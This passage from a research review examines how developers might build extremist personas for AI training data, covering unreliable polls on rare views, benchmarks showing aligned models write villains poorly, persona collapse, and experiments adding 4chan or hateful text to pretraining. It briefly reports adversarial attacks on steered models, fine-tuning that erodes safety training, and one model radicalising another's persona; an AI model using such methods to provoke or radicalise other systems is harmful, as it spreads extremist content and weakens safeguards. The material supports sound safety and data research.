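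Filters would let other personas through too easily. The text that presented extreme ideas as normal is of a type often written to stay within a platform's rules, and a polite persona who advocates expulsion might pass in the same way. Developers also shouldn't assume that a filter that works on right-wing extremism works on other kinds. The Dolma documents barely test how well these models recognise jihadist writing, even though the UK government called Islamist extremism a predominant threat in its 2026 plan.

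Developers who use a Persona Generator have one advantage over people who filter web text, because they can filter on each persona's assigned position on a moral axis instead of using a classifier to infer it. They would still need to check that the finished texts match the assigned positions.

### One in five young Americans, or 3 per cent

To restore real proportions, a developer also needs to know how common a view is among people, but polls can be badly wrong about rare views. In December 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,500 American adults whether they agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Increasing numbers of Americans say antisemitism is a serious problem* reported that 7 per cent agreed, including 20 per cent of those under 30 and fewer than 1 per cent of those 65 or over.

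The Skeptic's *How many young people deny the Holocaust?* lists newspapers in several countries that repeated the result for young adults. The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth*, the article that presented the poll, found little difference by education and suggested that social media might be part of the cause.

The non-partisan Pew Research Center repeated the question with the same wording in January 2024. It surveyed 5,140 adults from a panel that it recruits by mail from randomly selected addresses. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 3 per cent of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The Economist added a note about Pew's findings to its article that March.

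Robertson (2023), in *1 in 5 young Americans Think Holocaust was a Myth*, put the number of young respondents at about 200, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points around 20 per cent, too small to explain the gap. Pew attributes the gap to "bogus respondents", who join online panels for rewards and answer with as little effort as possible. They may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In an earlier online poll of volunteers, 12 per cent of adults under 30 and 24 per cent of Hispanic respondents told Pew that they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share is practically zero.

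Many of these people seem to say yes regardless of the question. If the true figure for young adults was 3 per cent, YouGov could have got a result of 20 per cent if about 46 per cent of its young respondents picked at random among the five possible answers, or if about 18 per cent always agreed. The second explanation is more plausible, because Pew has found that young and Hispanic volunteers are unusually likely to answer yes to ten or more of 16 unrelated questions.

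Some of Pew's 3 per cent may also be noise. Pew says it would not have chosen this question, because people who are unsure tend to agree with statements, "myth" is ambiguous, and some respondents may answer to express anger. Panels like Pew's keep out fake respondents, but *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) reports that very few of the people invited to such panels respond, which can bias the results in other ways.

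Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, adds that volunteer polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov is one of the better firms using them. He advises being especially careful when a result depends on a small group's answers to a sensitive question. Poll results on extremist views usually meet both conditions, so persona developers have good reason to be careful with them.

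### Support for political violence

Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, found a similar problem in surveys about violence. Researchers often ask respondents how justified it is for their own party to use violence for its political goals. The five possible answers range from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers have counted every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who picks at random therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence and 31 per cent of respondents answered at random, the survey would still report 24.8 per cent support.

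Westwood and colleagues instead described particular crimes and asked whether the attacker was justified. They also tested whether respondents could remember the state where the crime happened. In an experiment about a politically motivated shooting, 33.8 per cent of those who failed this test called the killing justified, compared with 4.4 per cent of those who passed. Their median estimate of support for violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with a median of 18.5 per cent for earlier estimates.

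Kalmoe and Mason, the researchers behind the widely used question, objected in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They argue that the state is an unimportant detail, and that aggressive people are more likely to miss it and more likely to sincerely support violence, so excluding respondents who miss it would remove some of the people the survey is meant to find. In their *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood and colleagues point out that they had also calculated limits that include inattentive respondents. Under generous assumptions, support in the whole sample was at most 6.86 per cent. They also cite other researchers who reached similar results with a different attention check.

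Later work supports part of each position. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes four checks in the same survey that agreed only modestly, with reported correlations between 0.41 and 0.47. People who pass such checks may not be typical of attentive people, and the resulting bias can be large in either direction. But IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports a survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions and found much less support for violence than recent polls, one of which had put it at 24 per cent. The evidence is strong that careless answers and vague questions inflate support, but it is still unclear how many genuine supporters an attention check removes.

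### The arithmetic of careless answers

Let p be the share of attentive respondents who hold a view, and r the share of all respondents who answer at random between yes and no. Half of the careless respondents say yes, so the poll shows:

apparent share = (1 − r) × p + r × 0.5

If p is 1 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the genuine answers contribute 0.95 per cent and the careless ones 2.5 per cent. The poll shows 3.45 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the apparent holders answered at random. The same 5 per cent of careless respondents matters much less for common views:

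| True share | Share in the poll | Apparent holders who answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 96% |
| 1% | 3.45% | 72% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 21% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 8% |

Careless answers push a poll's result towards 50 per cent, so they almost always make a rare view look more common.

Some bloggers call this noise the "Lizardman constant" and put it at about 4 per cent, but *Lizards and Less Wrong jargon* objects that it isn't constant. When Pew asked its submarine question, 24 per cent of Hispanic respondents claimed to have a submarine licence, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A developer therefore can't correct a poll by subtracting the same amount from every group.

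### How upweighting multiplies the error

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 personas from the records of this imaginary poll and wants the view to appear at ten times its real share. The right number would be 100 personas. Relying on the poll, the developer multiplies 3.45 per cent by ten and includes 345, about 250 of which come from careless answers. Copying the poll's proportions would have produced about 25 of these false extremists.

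The upweighting formula used for Persona Generators, with α set to 0.5, is a gentler method that reduces the relative error but increases it in percentage points. A view held by 1 per cent of people should make up 9.1 per cent of the personas, but the poll's figure of 3.45 per cent raises that to 15.9 per cent, so an error of about 2.5 percentage points becomes one of almost 7. If every band of opinion gets an equal share, the poll no longer affects the number of extremist personas, but nearly three quarters of the records used to create them still come from careless respondents. Resampling to the "real" proportions doesn't solve the problem either, because the developer would restore the view to the poll's 3.45 per cent.

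Building personas from these records also makes the noise harder to recognise. A bored respondent may have clicked "agree" without meaning it, but the persona's description will state that this person believes the Holocaust is a myth. The model then writes as a committed Holocaust denier, so the training text contains sincere-sounding hatred even if the respondent clicked at random.

The rest of the persona's profile is likely to be wrong too. A developer who used YouGov's figures would make most Holocaust deniers fairly young, while Pew found no difference by age. Westwood and colleagues found that noise can also exaggerate the link between personality and support for violence. Support was 82 percentage points higher among the most aggressive people than among the least aggressive when the survey used the older question and counted all respondents, but 20 points higher when it used specific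 questions and counted only attentive respondents. Personas based on the 82-point figure would make supporters of violence much more uniformly aggressive than they are, adding to models' tendency to write caricatures.

Asking about the view twice, in different words, helps somewhat. If genuine holders answer consistently and careless respondents answer each question independently, only a quarter of the careless respondents will say yes both times. In the example, the apparent share falls to 2.2 per cent, but 57 per cent of the apparent holders are still careless. One question should also be reversed, so that a Holocaust denier has to disagree with it. Otherwise, people who agree with everything will be counted as deniers.

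It may be better to look for extremists in groups where they are more common. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (2025), a report on a large American survey, notes remarkably high support for political violence among supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation, and of the militia movement. If 30 per cent of such a group held a view and 5 per cent of respondents were careless, the careless ones would account for only about one in twelve apparent holders. The developer could use interviews with these supporters to write the personas and a separate random-sample survey to decide how many to include. But people who openly support such groups may differ from those who hold the same views privately, so it would still be hard to base personas like the silent baker on evidence.

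## The Moral RolePlay benchmark: how well aligned models write repugnant characters

A developer who has an accurate description of an extremist still needs a model that can write as that person. Developers usually use a post-trained chat model, which has been taught to be honest, helpful and kind. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models are worse at writing bad people. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses characters from fiction, so it measures how well models portray villains in general rather than extremists.

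### Eight hundred characters from novels

The team, largely from the Chinese technology company Tencent, took a large collection of scenes from novels and had a language model sort the characters into four moral levels. Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the 54,591 portrayals, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. They gave each tested model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to play the part as an expert actor.

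| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to harm others | 2.62 |

To score a performance, another model listed every lapse from the character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is:

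S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the rating of the worst lapse, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a long dialogue.

The largest drop in score, 0.43, is between flawed but good people and egoists. Portrayals of villains score only 0.09 lower than those of egoists, so most of the drop already occurs with characters who are selfish but don't want to hurt anyone. Changing the prompt from the third person to the first made almost no difference, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help with villains.

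The gap between paragons and villains is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. One extra point of severity lowers a score by 0.5 or 0.6, so if the dialogues are equally long, the whole gap equals about one more minor lapse per character.

A difference that small is meaningful only if the judge is reliable. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify who was speaking in short dialogues, most of them from the same collection of novels. The best model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for people. Zhou and colleagues kept only passages that another model found hard, so judges should do better on ordinary scenes. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) compared a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human readers of role-play and found that the judge and the readers largely preferred the same models.

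### Shouting instead of scheming

For persona data, the kind of mistake matters more than the size of the gap. In one test scene, Maeve, a queen who manipulates people through charm, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insulted Erawan and gave away valuable information, and he shoved her. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. If Maeve spoke six times in each version, the formula would give her 1.4 in Claude's and 3.5 in GLM's.

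Yi and colleagues say that models commonly replace subtle malice with open aggression, but they don't count how often. Their results for individual characters and traits mostly fit this description. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive man in *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest villains to play, while Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, was among the hardest. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness brought some of the highest penalties. The researchers suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary aggression, though they didn't test this.

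The result for loyalty fits that explanation less well. Among the ten most common traits in the test set, loyalty had the highest penalty in villains, at 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruelty. Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so this may be chance. But many extremists probably see themselves as loyal defenders of their own group, so a model that writes cruelty better than loyalty would leave out much of what they think they are doing.

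*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which is mainly about how harmful fine-tuning damages a model's range of personas, also had ordinary models answer a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters. Scores for care and fairness were low even when loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale, so the models do seem able to combine a lack of care and fairness with other strong moral values in one character. However, answering a questionnaire in character is easier than writing a speech.

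### The part played by safety training

GLM-4.6 ranked first at writing villains but only tenth on Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode tied for first on Arena but ranked 14th of 18 at writing villains. Yi and colleagues attribute such differences to strong safety training. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the models differ in many other ways and Qwen3-Max, not a Claude model, had the lowest villain score.

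Better evidence comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, in which Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a model before and after the later stage of post-training that teaches it which answers to prefer. Fidelity rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7 points, in scenes with mostly moral characters, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in scenes with mostly immoral ones.

Another experiment reversed the morals of existing characters but kept their personal details. For one model, making good characters bad lowered the score by 22.2 points, while the reverse raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting a profile may lower its quality in either direction. If that lowers the score equally both ways, the moral change accounts for about 13 points and the rewriting for about 9. Human raters saw the same overall trend as the automatic judge.

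The portrayals worsened more sharply in characters' motivations than in their stable personality traits. If the same holds for an extremist, a model would preserve his temperament better than his reasons, which a developer needs if the data is to explain him.

Training on villains' lines can make a model better at playing them. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on role-play data in which villains spoke between 0 and 50 per cent of the dialogue. As the share rose, the model portrayed characters' knowledge and style better but did worse on tests of bias and offensiveness. Jun and colleagues narrowed the gap without any training, by amplifying the suppressed traits while the model writes.

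### Populations that settle in the middle

A model might play each persona passably and still produce a population with too little variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whole populations for this problem, called persona collapse. It gave the same 1,144 personas to eight models, four general-purpose and four specialised for role-play. Each persona had 26 attributes, such as age, religion, criminal record and politics. Playing each persona, the models completed a personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves.

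Xiao and colleagues used three measures of a population:

- Coverage is the share of real people, here 2,058 Americans who had taken the same questionnaire, with at least one persona close to them.
- Uniformity shows whether personas scatter naturally, which gives a value of about 0.5, or form tight clusters, which pushes it towards 1.
- Complexity estimates how many independent ways there are in which similar personas differ.

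On the personality questionnaire, coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. The model with the best coverage, Qwen3-4B, had a complexity of 7.3, about half the human value of 14.4. Seven of the eight models clustered more than the human sample, with uniformity values from 0.65 to 0.91, compared with 0.57 for humans. Increasing the population from 50 to 1,100 personas did little to close the gaps.

The moral results look even worse. On one socially sensitive question, two Qwen3-32B personas with very different backgrounds both chose 3, the neutral answer. The most conservative and most liberal groups of personas also clustered at 3. Across the dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave every persona the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, used nearly the whole scale, but ideology explained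 only 0.3 per cent of the variation in its answers.

These moral results support only limited conclusions. Xiao and colleagues prompted each persona to act as an impartial observer and decide whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. Liberals and conservatives may well agree about many such disputes, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison. Their four political categories, which combine left or right with liberal or communitarian, also don't include extremists.

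The same models exaggerated personality. Qwen3-32B followed the assigned traits most closely, but its personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge. On another task, however, its personas were near-identical moderates. Longer descriptions may not help, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas became more alike as researchers added attributes.

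In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a population would choose among several options. In one, 40 personas based on Turkish survey respondents each chose independently. In the other, the model estimated the shares for the whole population directly. Özkan ran four scenarios five times each and counted a run as collapsed if the personas' most popular option had a share more than 15 percentage points above that of the top option in the direct estimate. This happened in 17 of the 20 runs, so the reported 85 per cent is the share of runs that collapsed, not the share of personas that gave the same answer.

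Both predictions came from the same model, so the 85 per cent doesn't measure distance from real people. It may also overstate the collapse, because the direct estimates were more spread out than the survey answers Özkan checked them against. In a test against a real election, the personas gave the largest party 88.0 per cent of the vote, when it had won 42.6 per cent. Özkan explains that supporters of opposed parties looked alike because the survey lacked information about identity and candidates. A persona built from general values could similarly lack whatever made someone an extremist.

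In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues had one model try to make another model's persona more extreme. It succeeded, especially when it reinforced something the persona already believed. Researchers can also set extreme answers in advance, as in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), where the extremists' profiles specify their ratings. Either method can produce an extreme position, but the persona's reasons for it may still be unlike a real extremist's.

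### What ends up in the dataset

One model might make the baker who silently wants a minority driven out scream insults, while another might give him mild concerns about immigration. In both cases, the dataset would list an extremist persona but wouldn't contain his reasoning. The mild version does little direct harm, but the developer will wrongly think the data covers his view. The screaming version is worse because it adds offensive text without helping anyone understand that view, as opponents of such personas warn.

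Paglieri and colleagues score personas by their answers to a questionnaire. This method would detect a baker who is too mild but not one who is a caricature, because a screaming baker agrees with every hostile statement and so gets the same extreme scores as a convincing one.

The damage depends on how the persona is used. A hate-speech detector trained on caricatures may learn to recognise openly hostile language and miss a polite recruiter. A caricature used as a simulated user tests whether an assistant stays calm under abuse, but not whether it notices someone patiently seeking its agreement. If the baker is used as a rater and the model has turned him into a moderate, his ratings are mostly the model's own preferences labelled as an extremist's.

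The baker's ordinary preferences may be wrong too. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single persona attribute, such as appetite for risk, and found that unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, shifted in all 13 models they tested. When they stated explicitly to five of the models that the persona had no preference about the unrelated matter, the choices still shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 per cent of test cases, depending on the model. Giving the baker an extreme view could therefore also change his answers about music or tax, and make him more of a stereotype.

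These findings weaken the case for including extremist personas written by an arbitrarily chosen model, but they don't rule out better-written personas. GLM-4.6's portrayal of Maeve suggests that models differ enough to make comparing several worthwhile before generating thousands of texts.

### Fictional villains and real extremists

In the July 2026 conference version of their paper, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply beyond literary characters and that they tested mostly in English. Many villains in novels know that they are deceiving people, while an extremist may sincerely believe that he is doing right. He could be easier for a model to write, because he has nothing to hide, or harder, because the model has to show why hatred seems reasonable to him.

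That version also keeps the same ranking of 2025 models, so it is a poor guide to newer models. Some later evidence is consistent with the benchmark's findings. Jun and colleagues found the moral gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, and Özkan found a similar collapse in GLM-5.2, a successor to the model that wrote the best villains. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would write an extremist.

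Comparisons with real extremists would be more informative, but they seem to be scarce. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many checks of simulations against people, including one with 3,200 participants across 16 identities and others on personality, leadership and trust. Such checks are harder for hostile groups. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), which simulates conflict between groups, states that direct validation against human data isn't feasible for its design.

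A developer could still run a modest test by asking researchers who have interviewed former members of a violent movement to read real and simulated accounts, without knowing which are which, and list the reasons for joining given in each. The reasons found only in the real accounts would help the developer more than a fidelity score, because they would show what to add to the personas.

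## Training on hateful forum text: does exposure improve understanding and control?

If models portray extremists poorly, developers could instead train on what real extremists have written. Supporters argue that a model trained without hateful text won't recognise hatred, and that developers will struggle to steer it away from something it can't recognise. Researchers have tested both claims using real posts and tweets rather than personas. They mostly added this text during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large corpus.

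Much of the argument goes back to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on differently selected text. Models trained without the documents that a classifier rated as toxic wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxicity, even though every model later received the same training for that task. The strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the text and lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7 per cent on average.

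The models that identified toxicity best were trained on data from which an inverse filter had removed the least toxic documents. But that filter kept 92 per cent of the collection, so the result doesn't support training mainly on hateful text. Some of the ability also came from ordinary books. Removing the books from another collection, which made up about 7 per cent of its text, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3 per cent.

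### Why a rare feature is hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from recognition to control in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They proposed that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite afterwards.

Their reasoning depends on how models store information. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models have to represent more features than they have dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for feature i as:

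Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is an arrow of length one pointing in a feature's direction. The dot product of two arrows is 0 if they are at right angles, and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. A feature's entanglement is therefore its overlap with the other feature it overlaps most. For example, three features in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their directions are evenly spaced. If two are 20 degrees apart and the third is nearly at right angles to both, the first two have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17.

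Entanglement matters because developers can make a model less toxic by pushing its internal numbers away from the toxic direction. A push of ten units against toxicity also removes eight units of informality if the two directions overlap by 0.8, but only two if they overlap by 0.2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Some overlap may be unavoidable, since toxic text is usually negative.

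Li and colleagues first tested the idea by training a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences of symbols. With N features and M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which here is 0.43. The common sequences averaged about 0.8. The researchers made four of the sequences rare, and these were more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of the rare sequences sharply reduced their entanglement, but the benefit stopped once they were about as entangled as the others.

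### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues then trained several versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a collection of web text they treated as clean, and added text from the forum 4chan in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

Probes measured how well each model represented toxicity. A probe is a simple classifier that separates toxic from harmless text using only the activity in one attention head, a small part of the model. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan than in the model trained on C4 alone, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.0002). The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which is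 useful because developers can adjust those heads and leave the others alone.

However, high probe accuracy doesn't prove low entanglement, because a probe can detect toxicity well even if the direction it uses overlaps with informality. Li and colleagues measured that kind of overlap only in the tiny model. They also compared probes only for the two extremes, while the best results for control came from a version in between.

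The added text did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on the same total amount of text, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan to 32.8 per cent when 4chan made up 20 per cent of the training data.

### More toxic before steering, less toxic after it

Li and colleagues controlled the models mainly through inference-time intervention, or steering, which pushes the activity of 30 selected attention heads away from the toxic direction as a model writes. They used weak, medium and strong versions. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

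They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen's prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100. In the table, loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

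| Method | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
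| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was considerably more toxic than the clean one without detoxification, but less toxic with any of the methods, although supervised fine-tuning made only a slight difference. Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10 per cent, then increased but stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15 per cent. Li and colleagues don't present either figure as a general rule, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

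The researchers conclude that their method offers a better trade-off between low toxicity and ability than other methods. The Toxigen results support this well. The weakly steered 4chan model had a toxicity score of 16.3, while two methods that label toxic text during pretraining scored 22.0 and 19.0 with slightly higher losses. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage depends on steering strength. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses, but the clean model was slightly less toxic, at 13.3 against 14.3. The gains may have been larger on Toxigen because the researchers had fitted their probes to Toxigen texts.

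Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it also made the 4chan model worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like choosing among 25 equally likely next words instead of 14. An automated attack meant to provoke harmful answers from the strongly steered models succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 prompts with the clean model and 38.5 per cent with the 4chan model. That difference is 15 prompts and could be due to chance.

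Steering also works only while it is applied. Anyone with a copy of the model can turn it off, and without it the version trained on 4chan text is more toxic than the other version.

A more basic problem is that 4chan is more informal, quarrelsome and conversational than C4, as well as more hateful. Li and colleagues didn't train a version of Olmo on the same amount of harmless forum chat, so their results can't separate the effect of hateful content from that of forum language.

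### Detectors trained on banned communities

*HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) adapted BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, to detect hate speech. The researchers continued its training on almost 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The new model learned to produce contempt as well as detect it. When the researchers had it complete a sentence about women, its three most likely words were all insults, while BERT's included "encouraged".

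The researchers then trained both models on three sets of labelled tweets and compared their macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to the abusive and harmless classes. HateBERT scored 76.5 on abusive language, compared with 72.7 for BERT, and 51.6 on hate speech against migrants and women, compared with 48.0. On offensive language, its lead of 80.9 to 80.3 was within the normal variation between runs. HateBERT did worse than BERT in one test across datasets, scoring 55.5 to BERT's 59.0 when trained on the hate speech tweets and tested on abusive language.

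Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Love Not Hate*, pointed out that this comparison lacked a control. HateBERT may have improved from training on social media posts, hateful or not. To test this, they collected about 40 million tweets each in Marathi and Hindi. For each language, they used a classifier to pick out the million most hateful and the million least hateful, and drew a million at random. They continued training the same model on each set, then trained it to detect hate speech. The table shows macro F1 on five detection tasks.

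| Task | No extra tweets | Most hateful | Least hateful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, MahaHate, two classes | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Marathi, MahaHate, four classes | 79.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Marathi, HASOC | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Hindi, HASOC | 76.0 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Hindi, CONSTRAINT | 46.5 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 46.1 |

Of the three sets, the hateful tweets gave the best result on one Marathi task and the worst on the other four tasks, where the model would have done better with no extra tweets. Most of the differences are small, but the results give little reason to think that HateBERT's training helped because the text was hateful.

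These results also don't show that a developer should remove all hateful text. In the samples that the researchers labelled by hand, 37 per cent of the Marathi tweets and 40 per cent of the Hindi ones were hateful. So the random sets contained many hateful tweets, as did the full collections of 40 million, which gave the best result on every task. Every model was also trained on labelled hateful tweets in the final stage, and those may have taught it most of what it needed.

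Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied partisan text instead. They continued training the language model RoBERTa on news or Reddit posts from the left or the right. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, so their results concern the effect of political viewpoint rather than hatred.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models differed in how well they detected hatred of particular groups. The model trained on left-leaning news was best at detecting hatred of Black, Muslim, Jewish, Asian, Latino and LGBTQ+ people. For hatred of Black people, it scored 89.9, compared with 88.0 for the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The left-leaning Reddit model was best for women. The right-leaning news model was best for men and for Christians, scoring 89.6 for Christians against 87.8 for the left-leaning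 news model. The right-leaning Reddit model was best for white people but worst for men, so the pattern isn't perfectly partisan.

On one dataset, combining the partisan models raised balanced accuracy from 88.8 per cent, the score of the best single model, to 90.2 per cent. On another, it rose from 90.2 to 91.8. This is some evidence for including a range of viewpoints. But combining models often helps even if their training was similar, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare their mixture with a combination of politically similar models.

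They also suggest that someone who wants to detect white supremacist hatred might train a model on communities that criticise white supremacy. This is nearly the opposite of HateBERT's approach, because the model would learn to recognise a view from its opponents' arguments.

More recent general-purpose models do well without special training on hateful forums. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*. The best, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, reached a macro F1 of 86.3 on a merged dataset, slightly ahead of RoBERTa's 85.6. With standard training, all six scored below 50 on a collection that included much implicit hate speech, which avoids openly hateful words. More examples of open abuse are unlikely to help much with detecting implicit hate speech.

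### Harmful text, explained or removed

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing harmful text can also weaken control. They rated web pages for safety and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of those pages. They then gave each model safety training and fine-tuned it on maths problems, which tends to undo some of the safety training. After the fine-tuning, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 per cent for the model pretrained on only the safest pages.

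The larger improvements came from changing how the harmful material was presented. Adding harmful pages that a model had rewritten to provide context reduced compliance to 33.6 per cent. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1 per cent, and texts explaining the moral reasons reduced it to 20.0 per cent. In one rewritten page, a listing for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child, so the trained model learned about hatred without learning to write as someone who endorses it.

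But removal works well for some kinds of harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers suggest that exposure may help with tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge, while filtering works for specific facts found in few documents.

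This is still a hypothesis, but some later work is consistent with it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for removing hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent, while a method aimed at toxic directions in several layers of the model reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent. This suggests that, for extremist personas, instructions for an attack should be treated differently from the attacker's opinions. Deleting the instructions may keep a model from learning them, but the model may still express contempt even if the opinions are deleted.

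Other studies have reduced toxicity by limiting exposure. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method for suppressing the influence of toxic words during training. The method made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text before training substantially reduced toxicity with a negligible effect on other tasks. Together, these results show that a developer can get a less toxic model without adding 4chan data, though neither rules out Li and colleagues' approach.

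Filtering may also reduce general ability simply because it leaves less text to learn from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted all the toxic sentences, 3.4 per cent of the total, from a small training corpus. Social bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. Longpre and colleagues had already suggested that having less text might explain the loss of general ability in their own models.

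Filters can remove text that people have good reasons to keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators considered the harm of keeping and of deleting individual sentences, and one objected to a deletion because it would remove some political points of view. That objection is a stronger reason to filter carefully than to add hateful text.

### From forum posts to personas

Real forum posts can contain slang, coded references and arguments that are new to a model. A model writing as a persona can only recombine what it has already learned about extremists, so adding personas won't supply a movement's latest code words if the model hasn't learned them. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by inferring their hateful personas from real 4chan posts, but models still wrote the final texts.

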